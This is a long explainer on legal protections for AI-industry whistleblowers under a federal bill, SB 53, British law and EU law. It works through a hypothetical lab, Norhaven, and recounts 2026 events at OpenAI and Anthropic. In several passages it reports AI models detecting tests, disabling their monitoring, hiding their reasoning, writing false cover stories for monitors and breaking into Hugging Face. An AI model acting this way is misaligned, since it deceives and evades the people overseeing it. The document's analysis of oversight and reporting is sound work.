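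The bill gives whistleblowers six years to go to court, though Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes this as the time limit for filing a claim. Whistleblowers must first complain to the Labor Department, and for that step the bill borrows the procedure of an aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days. A judge could decide that someone who waited a year had lost the right to complain and therefore to go to court. Congress could prevent this by writing a deadline for complaints into the bill.

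### Gaps in the federal bill

In July 2026 the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank, published a joint analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In it, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to strengthen it.

Gitau and colleagues object most strongly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the employer's response was inadequate, while the employer could defend itself by pointing to even a cosmetic response. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill protects anyone who *reasonably believes* the response was inadequate. But the phrase also causes a problem if the researcher is the first person to notice the danger. Norhaven has not yet had a chance to respond, so his first report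 might not describe a "violation" at all. Removing the phrase, as they propose, would solve both problems.

The bill also covers breaches of federal law but not state law, although states have passed most of the rules on frontier AI. An employee who reported a breach of SB 53 would get federal protection only if the breach also violated federal law or involved a danger that the company had handled badly. Luskin wants the definition to include a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols, and cites concerns about rushed testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni in 2024.

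The bill also leaves outside evaluators exposed to retaliation by the AI company whose model they test. Suppose Norhaven gives a testing firm access to a model, and one of the firm's employees finds that Norhaven has published only the good results. The bill would forbid the firm from punishing her for reporting this. But Norhaven doesn't pay her, so it is not her employer under the bill and could cut off her access. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

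Congress has corrected this kind of omission before. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department's narrow reading of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act contributed to the dismissal of over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases. Many failed because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

The size of the remedy could depend heavily on whether the court counts equity as back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If the researcher earns that amount, half of it in shares, and wins his case two years after losing his job, he has lost $557,000 in cash pay. Double back pay comes to about $1.1 million if the court counts only cash. That equals his total lost pay, with the shares valued at their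 original price, and leaves nothing extra to deter Norhaven. If the court counts shares as well, he gets about $2.2 million.

Gitau and colleagues argue that a remedy covering 20% to 30% of the real loss would be inadequate. In this example, a cash-only award covers that little of the loss only if the shares have risen to about six to nine times their original value. Anthropic's valuation rose by more than that between early 2025 and its listing, so such a shortfall is realistic at a fast-growing company.

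Many of the other gaps concern what happens before a case ends:

- The bill says nothing about immigration. A researcher on a work visa who loses his job may have to leave the country long before he wins.
- It provides no temporary order that would keep an employee in post while the Labor Department investigates.
- It doesn't expressly protect someone who refuses an unlawful order or helps a colleague make a report.
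- It has no fines for retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue per violation, which would be $400 million for a company with $40 billion in revenue.
- It has no rule against silencing agreements themselves, like the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

They would also presume retaliation if an employer punished someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer could show otherwise. California's general employment law already has such a presumption.

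The boldest proposal is to protect some disclosures to the public. An employee could go public if official channels had failed, or if they reasonably believed that using those channels would be futile or lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence, or that the danger was serious and imminent. Its proponents acknowledge that this would be unprecedented in the United States, but British and EU law already protect some disclosures of this kind.

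### Employers' objections

Employers' most substantial worry is that the bill would protect subjective complaints. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which advises employers, warned in June 2025 that companies might face claims over algorithms alleged to be biased or safeguards an employee considers insufficient. It also said that the bill could cover businesses that merely use AI, and that companies would have to preserve far more internal messages.

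The standard is stricter than the word "subjective" suggests. The employee's belief must be reasonable, and judges have decades of cases to work from because federal employees have long been protected when they report "substantial and specific" danger. Fisher Phillips's point about scope is stronger. The bill excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors, but it would probably cover a bank that uses AI to approve loans. Congress could limit the bill to frontier developers, but it would then not protect the bank's employees.

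An employer might also fear that someone about to lose their job for poor work would file a report to protect themselves. The best answer is Fisher Phillips's suggestion to keep records showing that the company treated the employee fairly and consistently. The proposed 90-day presumption would strengthen the employer's objection, because such an employee could time a report to trigger it.

Companies also have a legitimate interest in keeping model weights and security flaws secret. The bill mostly respects that interest, because it protects reports to the authorities and not to newspapers. But members of Congress cannot be sued for what they reveal in a floor speech, so an employee with sensitive technical details may do better to take them to an agency that routinely handles secrets.

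### Where the bill stands

The bill had not become law at the start of December 2026. It was introduced on 15 May 2025 and went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Grassley's office, describes a letter from 22 groups urging the committee's chairman to back the bill. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, Sayidali and colleagues reported. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500.

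If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and three of the bill's six original Senate sponsors are Democrats. The defence bill was also unfinished on 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described a push to add chip export limits to it.

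Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could weaken existing protection. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill, which is before a House committee, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. If Congress replaced SB 53's safety duties without equivalent whistleblower protection, California employees could lose half of what the statute now lets them report.

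### Britain

British law protects workers in any industry who warn about danger. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a failure, such as a danger to someone's health or safety or a breach of a legal obligation. The same test applies to voiding a silencing clause. The danger can be in the future if it is likely, and the worker's belief can be reasonable even if it is wrong.

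The worker must also disclose facts. "The model disabled its monitoring in 14 of 200 runs, and it can now change our servers" would probably meet this requirement, but "This company is reckless" probably would not.

Telling the employer or a lawyer requires nothing further. To tell a regulator, the worker must choose one from an official list of "prescribed persons" and reasonably believe that it covers the subject and that the information is substantially true. Britain has no general AI regulator, and its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, does not appear to be on the list.

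The engineer could try the Health and Safety Executive, which can receive concerns about dangers to the public from people's activities at work. That wording is broad enough to cover an AI laboratory, but no reported case seems to have tested it. Members of Parliament are also on the list and can receive concerns about any subject that another listed body covers.

A newspaper is not on the list, so a London engineer who talks to one faces stricter tests. He must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. He must also meet one of these conditions:

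- He has already made substantially the same disclosure to his employer or a prescribed person.
- He reasonably believes his employer will retaliate if he reports internally or to a prescribed person.
- No prescribed person covers the subject, and he reasonably believes his employer will conceal or destroy the evidence.

If the failure is "exceptionally serious", an engineer does not have to meet these conditions, but he must still act reasonably. An employment tribunal would consider in particular whom he told. It would probably be more sympathetic to an engineer who described the danger to a careful reporter than to one who posted the technical details online.

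British law doesn't require most private employers to set up a reporting channel. If Norhaven dismisses the engineer for making a protected disclosure, the dismissal is automatically unfair, however briefly he worked there, and compensation has no upper limit. If he applies within seven days of losing his job and his claim looks likely to succeed, the tribunal can order Norhaven to keep paying him until the hearing.

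### The European Union

The EU protects people who report a danger mostly by making it illegal to neglect the danger. Its 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and Article 87 of the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the act. Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026.

A rule that covers only breaches would usually suit AI poorly, but the AI Act requires companies with the most capable general models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". An official code of practice lists loss of control as one of these. If the researcher worked in Dublin and Norhaven had ignored his evidence about a model it sold in Europe, he could report that Norhaven had failed in this duty. His case would be harder if Norhaven used the model only internally, because the act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market.

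The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true and within the directive's scope. The directive protects people including contractors, shareholders, directors, job applicants and employees of suppliers. Companies with at least 50 workers must generally run an internal channel that acknowledges a report within seven days and gives feedback within three months, but the person can report directly to an authority instead.

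The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. It accepts reports in any official EU language from people with a professional connection to a model provider. They can stay anonymous and still answer the office's questions through the tool. The AI Act's protection against retaliation did not yet apply during the tool's first eight months.

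The directive also protects a person who makes a public disclosure after reporting to an authority, if the authority took no appropriate action in time. A person who goes public without first reporting to an authority is protected if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the danger to the public interest is imminent or manifest, or that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or have little chance of success.

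If the company acts against someone who made a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. Each EU member state sets its own remedies and penalties, so the result may differ between Ireland and France. Someone employed in California can send information to the AI Office but would have trouble enforcing European employment rights against an American employer.

### The four concerns under each law

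The table shows how each law applies to the four kinds of concern at Norhaven, assuming that the person works where the law applies and reports the concern to an authority that the law recognises.

| Law | Breach of law | Broken public commitment | Danger that breaks no rule | Disagreement of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Breaches of SB 53; others under California's general law | Yes, if it is in a large developer's safety framework | Only if the risk is catastrophic | No |
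| New York and Illinois general laws | Yes | Only if it is also illegal or dangerous | Yes, if substantial and specific | No |
| Federal securities law | Securities breaches | Only if it misled investors | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Federal law only | Only if it breaks federal law or leaves a danger unanswered | Yes, if the company responded badly | No |
| Britain | Yes | Only if it is also a legal obligation or endangers someone | Yes, if it is likely to endanger someone | No |
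| EU | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed laws | Only if EU law required the step | Only if the company neglected a duty to deal with it | No |

The policy analyst may still have a case despite the last column. Her view that Norhaven should wait six months isn't protected anywhere, but reporting the test results behind it might be. If the results show a serious danger, she can report them without mentioning the release date. If Norhaven has a good answer to the results and she just disagrees with it, an authority has little to act on.

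### Four people, six sets of rules

Four people at or around Norhaven now report concerns. A safety researcher in San Francisco tells an authority about the model that detects when it is being tested. An evaluator at a testing firm under contract to Norhaven reports that Norhaven hid bad results. An engineer in London gives a newspaper the same facts the researcher reported, after his managers ignored them. Norhaven's chief financial officer reports that the company told investors a model had passed tests it had failed. The table shows how each person would fare under each set of rules.

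| Law | Safety researcher | Contracted evaluator | Engineer who tells a newspaper | Chief financial officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protected if he reasonably believes the risk is catastrophic or Norhaven broke SB 53 | Not protected | Not protected | Probably not, since safety isn't her job; California's general law should cover her |
| New York and Illinois general laws | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific; in New York he must usually try the employer first | Probably not, because the conduct is not her employer's | Not protected | Protected |
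| Federal securities law | Only if the danger made statements to investors misleading | Possibly, if Norhaven is listed and misled investors | Not protected | Protected if she tells the SEC |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Protected if he reasonably believes Norhaven responded badly | Protected from her firm, but not from Norhaven | Not protected | Protected |
| Britain | Protected if he picks the right prescribed person | Protected from her firm; from Norhaven only if she in effect works there | Probably protected, if he wasn't paid and acted reasonably | Protected |
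| EU | Protected if the danger points to a breach of the AI Act | Protected, including if Norhaven cancels her firm's contract in revenge | Protected if an authority failed to act, would be no use, or the danger is imminent | Protected |

A chief financial officer's fiduciary duty doesn't prohibit her from reporting a securities violation to the SEC. But her position may make her ineligible for an SEC award, because the agency restricts awards for officers who learned of the wrongdoing from another person or through the company's compliance system. She can still qualify in some cases, such as when 120 days have passed since the company's senior compliance staff learned of the problem.

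The engineer loses protection under every American law in the table because he went to a newspaper. His earlier report to his managers helps him in Britain, but under the EU directive he would also have needed to report to an authority, unless one of the exceptions applied.

### Has anyone used these channels?

No court appears to have published a ruling on SB 53's whistleblower provisions or Article 87 of the AI Act, and neither California nor the AI Office appears to have published how many reports it has received. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised totals every year, beginning in 2027. British regulators on the official list generally publish how many disclosures they receive, but they don't count AI cases separately.

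The best-known report to an American authority about a frontier developer is the 2024 SEC complaint about OpenAI's agreements with staff. It used an older channel and concerned contracts rather than a dangerous model. In Britain, Andreas Kirsch called his September 2026 complaint about Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism a protected disclosure, but no tribunal is known to have ruled on it.

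The lack of public cases doesn't prove that nobody has reported a danger. Authorities keep such reports confidential, and California exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. An employer that never learns about a report can't retaliate against the person who made it, so a successful report may leave no court record.

Insiders' reports can be valuable, as they have been in other fields. According to Justice Department figures that Luskin cites, whistleblower tips accounted for nearly $53 billion of the civil fraud money the United States recovered between 1987 and 2023, around 70% of the total. Those whistleblowers could claim a share of the money. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act offers no reward, and a warning that prevents a disaster doesn't lead to a fraud settlement that could fund one.

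The first people to rely on the AI laws will bear the burden of finding out what the laws' terms mean. In an early SB 53 case, the company's lawyers would probably begin by arguing that the person was not a "covered employee". Before he reports anything, the researcher can prepare for that argument by asking his own lawyer to check his job description and recent assignments for evidence that managing safety risks is part of his work.

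## Giving information to evaluators and journalists

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An authority that sues a company can ask the court to order it to hand over documents, which an outside evaluator can't do. Evaluators work under an agreement with the company that sets what they may see and usually requires them to keep most of it confidential. Journalists have made no such agreement and can publish whatever they can confirm, but they have no right to see anything the company holds.

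American law protects many reports to an authority but generally does not protect conversations with an evaluator or a reporter. An insider who talks to either therefore depends on the company's permission or on staying anonymous.

A journalist can promise to keep a source's name secret, and the law sometimes protects that promise. A California judge can't hold a journalist in contempt for refusing to name a source. English courts can order a journalist to name a source only if it is necessary for justice, national security or the prevention of crime or disorder. But the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972) that the Constitution doesn't excuse reporters from answering a grand jury's questions. An employer can also look for the source among its own staff without involving the journalist.

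### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI ran such a search in September 2026 and by early October had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

All three had helped to write a 2025 paper arguing that companies should preserve people's ability to read a reasoning model's "chain of thought", the notes it writes while working through a problem. The fullest account of what followed is a Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer of 2026, some AI company staff were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer and write down less. Balesni and some colleagues drafted a proposal that companies should agree not to build models whose notes people can't see. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised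 him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he then sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

Korbak also dealt with Greenblatt on another matter. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carry out a limited inquiry, and assigned Korbak to the team working with METR. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on both OpenAI's Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

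On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". The company was investigating the leak within weeks. Security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff saw that some of the three had set their Signal messages to disappear. California law generally bars employers from demanding employees' personal messages but makes an exception for investigations of misconduct, so the request may have been lawful. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

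OpenAI first said only that the three researchers had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three had just published. They denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns, and said the company would stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They also agreed with the letter that the whole industry, including OpenAI, must commit to keeping models monitorable.

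The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board and to its safety and mission committees. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they wrote that how OpenAI handled their dismissals had chilled a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in. They also denied being the source of The Information's article, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

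Each describes a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak says the company told him he had "interacted with a third party through unsanctioned channels", and he answered that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni says his offence was "speaking too much to third-party safety organisations", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

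### What is established and what isn't

Nobody disputes that OpenAI investigated a leak, that it had assigned Korbak to work with METR, or that he used Signal to reach Greenblatt. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved Signal, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

The main allegation is that the three shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) attributes this allegation to the Journal's first report. All three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, and Greenblatt denies giving The Information anything confidential. Balesni also alleges that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate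 interests, which OpenAI denies.

Neither side has said what the sensitive information was. OpenAI hasn't described the breach that went "beyond" the letter, and the researchers say they never received a written explanation. The company doesn't appear to have announced whether it found The Information's source. It is unclear who authorised Balesni to speak to Greenblatt, or whether the permission covered sending him a document.

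Wiblin thinks the varied reasons look like pretexts, especially because all three meetings took place at the same time. It could also be that OpenAI investigated a leak, never found the leaker, and found other faults in the people it examined. Wang's case doesn't fit that explanation well, because OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with her access to the email itself. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They are common, but they also erased a record that might have cleared him. The public evidence suggests that Korbak broke a rule about messaging apps, but it doesn't show that anyone leaked a secret or give a clear reason for dismissing Wang.

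Korbak had permission to talk to METR and still lost his job, at least partly because of how he communicated with them. An employee who works with outsiders should get written permission that names the people, the subjects and the channels.

### The terms OpenAI gave its evaluators

On 12 September, after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six technology companies signed in late September. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge.

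| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which staff Apollo may speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial, error and reward) | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; a second, broader assessment isn't settled |
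| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, with their raw chains of thought | No publishing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

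Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, described the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and pays for computing but not for Transluce's work. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. The full findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce will also tell the public what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

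Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the company's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of its deal with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". METR said OpenAI had already redacted some of its findings from an earlier pilot.

Apollo also agreed not to publish information based on its discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

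These terms don't meet Altman's pledge. Transluce itself wrote that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz considered the assessments worthwhile but noted that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If Norhaven had only evaluators like these, none of them would be assigned to examine the product manager's complaint about the late tests.

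Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much of it. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so it isn't a neutral critic, but its criticism rests on terms the assessors published. The article also cites METR's own standard from October that outside researchers should ideally have code and infrastructure access comparable to an employee's.

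OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It plans a follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 that will last about eight weeks and allow broader access. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in keeping its model designs secret. Anthropic promised METR "employee-like access," including office space and internal tools, but it also keeps its model architectures from METR.

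### Telling an evaluator something unwelcome

Suppose Norhaven adopts the terms Apollo accepted, and its researcher wants to tell the evaluators about the model that detects tests. If he isn't on the approved list, the evaluators have to involve Norhaven before having a substantive conversation with him. Norhaven then knows he approached them, even if he says nothing more.

If he is on the list, he can talk to the evaluators, but they can't publish his account on his word alone. When they ask Norhaven to confirm it, Norhaven learns what somebody said, and with a short list of approved staff, it could probably work out who. If Norhaven refuses to confirm it, the evaluators can report the refusal, but readers still won't learn that the model detects tests.

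The attestation rule has a sensible purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or may repeat gossip that would look like fact in an independent report. But it makes an evaluator a poor person to confide in. An approved employee can do more by suggesting where to look, such as which test transcripts to request. If Norhaven provides them, anything the evaluators learn from them is their own finding and needs no confirmation.

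Anthropic told its staff to share information with METR except in listed categories, so an Anthropic employee who describes a worrying test to METR is doing what the company asked. An OpenAI employee outside the approved list who did the same would be bypassing the company's rules. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list and can seek statements from the company about things they learn informally, but neither process keeps the employee's name from OpenAI.

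Fear may restrict these conversations more than the written terms do. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules could include a promise that evaluators may speak to any employee in confidence. Until OpenAI makes that promise, its employees can safely give an evaluator unwelcome facts only in a conversation the company has approved. A regulator is usually the better choice for reporting a serious danger that the law covers.

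### Talking to a journalist

An insider should agree on terms with a reporter before saying anything important. "On the record" means she may print his words with his name. "On background" usually means she may use what he says and describe him in general terms, such as "a current employee." "Off the record" usually means she may not publish it, though she may try to confirm it elsewhere. Reporters use these phrases differently, so he should say exactly what he means by them.

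The details that make the researcher's story believable also help his employer identify him. Suppose 400 people at Norhaven know about the unreleased model, 30 have seen the test results, and 4 were in the room when an executive dismissed the results. A story that quotes the executive narrows the possible sources to those four. The researcher could tell the reporter everything so that she can judge whether he is reliable, and agree with her that she will publish only what all 30 know. Documents would persuade her more than his word, but copying them may break his confidentiality agreement and leave a trace in Norhaven's systems.

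### The Axios report on unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report based almost entirely on unnamed sources. It cites more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the most powerful internal models can be safely released. In internal tests, according to the sources, the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain, and some hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The sources also said staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all, and that employees feared executives would choose profits over safety.

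OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that a model can still be dangerous if only the company's own staff use it, and that Anthropic might go more slowly or show restraint even at its own expense. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed training a recent model to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that Axios printed no response from executives to the charge about profits. Anthropic's remark about cost comes close to a response, but only the company's conduct could prove that the remark is true.

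More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, and makes it very unlikely that the debate was invented. It is much weaker evidence of how many employees agree, because the companies have thousands of staff, some of the sources work elsewhere, and worried people have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. Axios didn't say how the sources divide between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Their number also counts for less if they depend on one another. Colleagues read the same internal posts and attend the same meetings, and one source may introduce a reporter to the next. Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem in surveys. If *n* people have errors with an average correlation of *r*, they are worth about

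*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. With *r* at zero, everyone goes wrong for their own reasons, and with *r* at 1 they all repeat the same mistake. If *r* is 0.2, which is only a guess, 25 sources are worth about 4.3 independent ones and 5 sources about 2.8. Five times as many people then provide only about half as much again.

The report's reliability also depends on what its sources could see. Someone who had read the test transcripts could say whether a model hid its reasoning. Axios describes the people who feared for safety as having "direct knowledge of the implications of releasing these models", which could mean they ran the tests or heard about them in a meeting. No source can observe whether executives will choose profits, so that part of the report is a forecast.

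The report is weakest on details that outsiders could check. It omits the models' names, the test dates and the share of runs in which a model deceived its monitors. Reuters' November report on security at OpenAI cited only five people, but they described particular faults, such as the shared code repository. OpenAI had to respond to those specifics and partly confirmed them. An outsider can learn more about whether the problem is real from those five people than from the two dozen.

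People speaking under their own names have supported some of what Axios reported. In September Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Neither spokesperson is quoted as denying that the models are hard to control. That is only modest evidence for the claim, because companies often avoid discussing unreleased products whether or not a story is true.

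The report is good evidence that staff at both companies are seriously arguing about whether to release more powerful models or even train them. It is much weaker evidence of how common these views are or how badly the models behave. Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserve to hear from the employees directly. A congressional hearing could get the missing details under oath, but witnesses who testified publicly would lose the anonymity that probably persuaded them to talk.

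Apollo's pilot may test the claim about hidden reasoning sooner. Its second report is to cover whether people could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempts at subversion. If Apollo finds that they couldn't, it can publish that conclusion even if OpenAI makes it redact the evidence.

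## Speaking publicly, in post or on leaving

Readers of an anonymous report have to trust the reporter's judgement of her sources. If an insider speaks under his own name, they can check what he worked on and question him directly, but his employer also knows who to blame. The Norhaven researcher could speak publicly while still employed, or he could resign first.

Resigning would change little about what he can say publicly. His confidentiality agreement continues after he leaves, so he couldn't publish the test results whether he stayed or resigned. He could still give his opinion, unless he has signed a non-disparagement clause. His choice mostly affects what Norhaven can do to him, how much he continues to learn about its work, and how much say he keeps there.

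### What each choice costs

If he stays, he keeps his salary, his chance to earn more shares and his access to new models. But most American companies can dismiss someone for a public statement, because the constitutional right to free speech restrains the government, not private employers. California forbids employers to control their employees' political activities, which its courts have read broadly to include promoting a cause. This might protect him if he campaigned for a safety law, but probably not if he called Norhaven's product reckless. He could also keep his job but lose influence if managers stopped inviting him to meetings.

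If he resigns, he gives up his pay and the shares he hasn't yet earned, but Norhaven can no longer dismiss him. He can call the company irresponsible without having to keep working with its executives, and he has time to testify or campaign. But his knowledge soon goes out of date, so if he leaves in March, he can't say how a model trained in June behaves.

How much influence he loses, and over what, depends on his job. An engineer who makes models more capable takes some labour out of the race when he leaves, at least until the company replaces him, while a safety researcher who leaves takes labour away from making them safe.

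A person who fears extinction can have a coherent reason to stay at an AI company. Suppose a safety researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10% and thinks her work cuts that risk by a thousandth. Her work would then lower the chance by 0.01 percentage points, which among 8 billion people means 800,000 lives saved on average. But nobody can check her estimate of how much her work helps. If her presence mainly makes the company look careful, or her methods make its models easier to sell, she may even be increasing the risk.

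### Evan Hubinger, who stayed

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger publicly backed him while still working there. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to solve it. According to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*, he also stressed that current models pose a relatively low risk. He fears future systems that can improve themselves.

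The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that a personal probability for something that has never happened is not a measurement, and some researchers put the figure close to zero. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is more useful. He works on the problem every day, whereas a former employee could only have said that no plan existed when he left. Anthropic could have refuted Hubinger by publishing a plan. When the company answered Coxon, it pointed instead to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, and claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", as quoted in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

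Anthropic is not known to have punished Hubinger or Samuel Marks, the other current employee who backed Coxon that week. Its chief executive had warned of catastrophe for years, so their posts embarrassed it less than they would have a company that plays down the danger. Staff at such a company might be punished for similar posts.

Critics asked why people with these beliefs keep working. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport accused the two men of declaring that they had no interest in stopping. Neither wrote that in the posts Newport quotes, and Hubinger had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow AI development.

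Newport has a better argument about which systems are dangerous. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow type of AI agent that runs for days without supervision, with hacking tools and with its safeguards removed. He argues that companies could stop building these agents and lose almost no revenue. An employee who agrees with him can make that specific demand at work. Hubinger would probably find it insufficient, because he expects superintelligence and Newport doubts that agents of this kind can ever become superintelligent.

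### The July letter

The letter Hubinger signed, *Pacing the Frontier*, was published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces the full text. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They said competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

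They did not say what the tools should be or ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

At launch it had 1,134 signatories, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. They included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Of all the signatories at launch, 267 withheld their names. By September there were more than 1,300. Dario Amodei signed as Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

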